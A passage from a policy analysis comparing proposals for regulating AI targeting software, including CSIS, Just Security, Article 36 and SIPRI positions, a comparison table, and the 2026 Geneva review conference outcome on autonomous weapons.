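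CSIS also describes the result more broadly than its own definition allows. It writes that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording has no exception for human approval and would include the single proposal. It would also include a program that sends shells to a gun battery, because the shells can kill people. The difference between the definition and this description suggests why drafters of such definitions keep the intervention test. Without it, they need another way to separate targeting from the rest of a headquarters' work.

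The word "capable" could also make the definition too broad. A model that needs approval to attack today may not need it after an administrator changes one setting. If reviewers counted everything that a change of settings could enable, they would have to classify every headquarters model with a link to a drone as an autonomous weapon. But staff could change a model's classification in an afternoon if only its present settings counted. The directive's rule about intended modes offers a compromise, in which reviewers could examine any setting the system is meant to offer.

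CSIS supports its reading by pointing out that the President's memorandum treats AI as a "technology stack" of several layers. This is weak support, because the memorandum uses that term mainly for security and for intelligence on foreign AI. The memorandum requires all AI that the agencies adopt, including software that is not a weapon, to be controllable. So targeting software already has to meet some standard of assurance, although no senior official has to approve it before use.

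CSIS wants the armed forces to build a shared system for directing drones from any manufacturer and to start experimenting with autonomy now, so its proposal is not mainly an attempt to slow things down. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Reviewing the directing software would probably delay this work, at least at first, but it would save some effort if the officials could examine one program that directs 50 kinds of drone instead of examining its pairing with each one separately.

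### Clarifying the existing categories

In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan argues for a smaller change, in which the directive would explain how tightly its categories apply, starting with the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon.

In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, but it is unclear whether these are still the group the commander chose. If a drone hits something unlawfully, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

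A clearer rule might require the drones to have tracked each tank without a break, or to ask the operator again once the formation had dispersed. It would also help with the batch plan if it stated that 30 named buildings are a specific group but that a replacement found during the night is not. It would not protect the flour store, because a building stays specific when its contents change, and the operator's selection would still be valid under the directive after the shells had been removed.

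Tan also wants the directive to explain where "agentic" AI belongs, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. The Pentagon would then have to answer the question about the single proposal, but Tan does not suggest an answer. The Pentagon could write that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon system. That would make the directive clearer but give critics of the definitions nothing else.

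Tan also concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone, which complicates any test of capability. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which refers to what the weapon "is intended" to do, is compatible with Tan's view. The chair of the UN expert group took nearly the opposite view, that the test is what a system can do. An American headquarters and a UN meeting could therefore classify the same software differently.

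Tan's approach requires no new category, few extra reviews and no change in what people mean by a weapon. It would mainly settle borderline cases under the existing rules, and the batch plan contains many of them.

### Separate rules for machine advice

The campaign group Article 36 would regulate AI targeting advice itself. Its statement of 27 March 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. It says the rules should prevent such systems from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death. States should also be able to trace how a recommendation was produced, and should disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these cause. People should have a right to keep their personal data out of the systems.

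This is the only one of the proposals that clearly covers the model's single recommendation whatever the officer does. During the halt, the model could not recommend the warehouse at all. Once the rules were in place, an officer who read the forty reports and reached an independent conclusion would probably comply, but one who read only the model's page would not. The batch plan would be very hard to defend unless people had studied each of the 30 files.

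That distinction fits the problem better than the definitions do, but it is difficult to enforce. An inspector can see that an officer clicked a button and opened a folder, but not whether the machine's page was still the primary basis for the decision, because that depends on the officer's reasoning. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people formed their own view first and still gave up most of the answers that the robot contradicted. An officer could sincerely report that a judgment was independent when it had mostly come from the model. A state could make the duty easier to verify by requiring at least one source that the model had not selected or summarized. That would also have given the officer a chance of finding the driver's note.

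The halt has a more serious drawback. It would stop careless recommendations, but it could also stop a model from recommending a safer alternative, such as the enemy's fuel store instead of a bridge that leads to a hospital. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits should not outweigh what they describe as the actual pattern so far, more attacks with little human evaluation. Evidence from Gaza supports their view that too little checking is dangerous, although the looser rules there seem to have mattered more than the software.

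The right to refuse the use of personal data would be even harder to apply. People in Gaza could not realistically have asked Israeli intelligence to remove their telephone records, and militants would have had the strongest reason to ask. The right is more practical against a company that sells location data to an army, and Guyot and Moyes want private companies to protect this right.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, consider where states should discuss such rules. States could add decision-support systems to their talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. They find that the two kinds of system have enough similarities and differences to justify any of these options, so the choice depends on political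 and institutional willingness. They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process and fund research to fill gaps in knowledge.

The choice depends most on how the harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake hurts somebody only when people act on it. This favours separate rules, because a stop button helps people control the weapon, while time and other sources help them check the advice. But Blanchard and Bruun also find that the distinction can blur in use. The countdown has both problems, since the officer has ten minutes to question written advice before the drone goes ahead.

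The table applies each option to the three arrangements in which the model does most of the work.

| Option | Single proposal | Batch plan | Countdown | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count targeting software as a weapon | Outside, because an officer approves | Inside if the model can replace sites | Inside | Over-breadth, if "capable" includes unused settings |
| Clarify the existing categories | Depends on where the Pentagon puts agentic AI | Clearer answer on replacements | Still autonomous if model and drone are one system | May confirm that advice is outside |
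| Halt AI target recommendations | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Over-breadth, since useful advice stops too |
| Allow them if AI is not the primary basis | Depends on the officer's own checking | Allowed only with a check of each site | Barred unless someone independently decides | A duty that outsiders can hardly verify |
| Add advice to the weapons talks | One set of talks for all three | The same | The same | Delay, and possibly a weaker text on weapons |
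| Start separate talks on advice | Separate talks | Both sets of talks | Mainly the weapons talks | Delay, and disputes about which rules apply |
| No specific approach | Existing law only | Weapons rules if the system qualifies | Weapons rules if the system qualifies | Existing duties that outsiders can hardly verify |

The single proposal is the closest of the three to what armed forces reportedly do now. A revised weapons definition would still not cover it unless the drafters also dropped the test of human intervention. Defenders of the definitions can fairly cite this in their support, since even researchers who set out to include software kept that test. Critics can reply that the safeguards attached to the definition are also worth applying to software that only gives advice. Realistic tests, monitoring for changes of use and a fresh review after a major change would all make sense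 for a model that proposes targets. The Pentagon could require these without calling the model a weapon, and could reserve the two senior approvals for software that can send a weapon to attack.

### The review conference in Geneva

The states in the UN weapons convention could have chosen among these options at their review conference in November 2026. They decided to keep working on autonomous weapons and did not set up anything separate for advice.

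Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru circulated a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries then voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

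That support was not enough, because the convention decides by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" the instrument and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the states had a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

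The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should take place over the next two years and establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are reasonable, because states now have a mandate to draft a text, which they lacked before, but any one of them can block it or prevent it from having legal force.

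The same talks are therefore unlikely to produce rules on advice soon. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and the definition that the expert group adopted in September covers only systems that include a weapon. In 2024, states removed a phrase about targeting-support software from an earlier draft. To put it back, they would need the agreement of governments that would not accept the word "negotiate".

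A separate process would avoid that obstacle if it were held in a forum that does not require consensus. Blanchard and Bruun note that the UN General Assembly's First Committee and a series of international summits on responsible military AI already discuss military AI more widely. A majority there could agree on standards for testing, records and independent sources, but could not bind states that stayed out, which might well include those with the most advanced targeting software.
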